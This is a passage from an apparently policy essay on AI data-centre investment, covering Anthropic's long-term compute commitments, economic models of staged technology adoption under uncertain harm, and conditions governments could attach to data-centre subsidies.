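Anthropic's wider obligations, which include leases, total $900.9 billion and run to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Some of its power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). But Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

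Some deals are more flexible. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google as needing only 90 days' notice to end after an initial period. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Flexibility is expensive, though. Cape Fear Advisors found that contracts lasting three to six months cost about $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $9.7–18.7 million for five-year contracts. At those prices, a five-year contract costs as much as 1.2 to 2.3 years of short-term rental. If prices stay the same, a company that is confident it will need the capacity for longer than that should commit. The price gap partly reflects today's shortage of chips, so it probably overstates the long-run price of being able to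 stop.

Even if a tenant such as Anthropic can easily leave a data centre, the owner still has the building and has to find another use for it. For society, the most important decision comes before anyone starts construction or orders the chips.

### Learning about harm before it spreads

The option to stop also matters for safety. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, and some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

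Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one lies ahead. In the paper's main example, that chance starts at 20%, and the disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. An industry should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it, so the least dangerous industries adopt first and adoption speeds up later.

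They assume that damage would be one to five times an industry's output, and that half of the industries using the technology couldn't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly because it makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

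In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this. A single tax for all industries would slow adoption but couldn't change which industries adopt first, which is a problem if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk industries adopt freely and makes the others wait.

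The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman emphasise that nobody knows the right inputs. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does harm of 3 in each. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Using AI in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, but suppose it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can then stop, the total is

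−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.34,

so trying AI is worthwhile even though the first period has a negative expected value. If they can't stop, the total is −0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.38, and they shouldn't start.

With AI, people learn both by using the technology and by waiting. Hospitals will discover some of a diagnostic tool's faults only by using it, and they can switch it off, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning at once. They prove that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on growth that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how companies learn or what they want. The proof doesn't give a number for the cap, which still depends on how likely and how bad the regulator thinks the harms are.

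A limit on data centres would slow cancer research along with every other use of AI, much as Acemoglu and Lensman's single tax would. Rules for particular uses could let low-risk medical tools go ahead while delaying riskier systems.

### What a government could ask for in return

Governments can most easily get data centres built in stages when companies want something from them, such as a tax break or a grid connection. They could attach three kinds of condition to granting it.

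| Condition | What it would test or protect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Further support depends on measured results | Whether the promised benefit is arriving | Medical results take years |
| Companies reserve computing time for medical research | Whether researchers gain from more of it | Laboratories may need data more |
| Developers pay for grid upgrades | Other customers' bills | Projects may move elsewhere |

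Many subsidies already have conditions, but these don't test the medical argument. Virginia's tax exemption generally requires at least $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs, which a data centre could provide without helping any patients. A government that subsidises data centres because they may cure disease could instead check whether AI-designed drugs pass phase II trials more often than other drugs, or whether laboratories with extra computing power make faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set triggers for reassessment in advance and tie them to things people can observe. If governments don't choose the measures in advance, companies can pick ones on which they have done well.

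Timing is a serious problem for these tests. A cancer drug may take eight years to get through trials and approval, while a chip lasts about five. By the time a government had final results, the owner would have thrown the chips away, so the government would have to rely on earlier, less reliable signs. But the short life of chips also gives governments a natural time for review. A state could exempt the first set from sales tax and decide whether to extend the exemption when the owner replaces them.

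Reserving computing time has good precedents. The US Department of Energy gives researchers time on its largest supercomputers through competitions judged by outside scientists. In 2020 a group of companies, universities and government laboratories offered free computing time for research on Covid. Reserving 5% of a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $425 million a year at Epoch AI's estimate, and would provide as much power as 25 of Eli Lilly's supercomputers. Many laboratories couldn't use that much. Credits that they could also spend on patient data or experiments would be better, and their spending would show what medical research lacks.

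Charging developers for grid upgrades is the easiest condition to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to predict medical breakthroughs. After AEP Ohio's rules made large data centres pay for most of the power they reserved, connection requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped projects may have gone to other states, but others were probably speculative, and the utility no longer has to plan for them.

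States face a prisoner's dilemma of their own, since a state that imposes conditions may lose projects to a neighbour that doesn't. Federal rules or an agreement between states would help. Governments also find it hard to keep to their own conditions. Under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, the government originally paid Intel as the company met milestones. In August 2025 it dropped the project milestones and paid Intel about $5.7 billion early, in a deal that made the government a large shareholder in the company.

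Waiting for good evidence can also do harm, including deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in regulating AI. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Building in stages reduces that dilemma only if the early stages are large enough to produce useful evidence and small enough that a government would be willing to stop.
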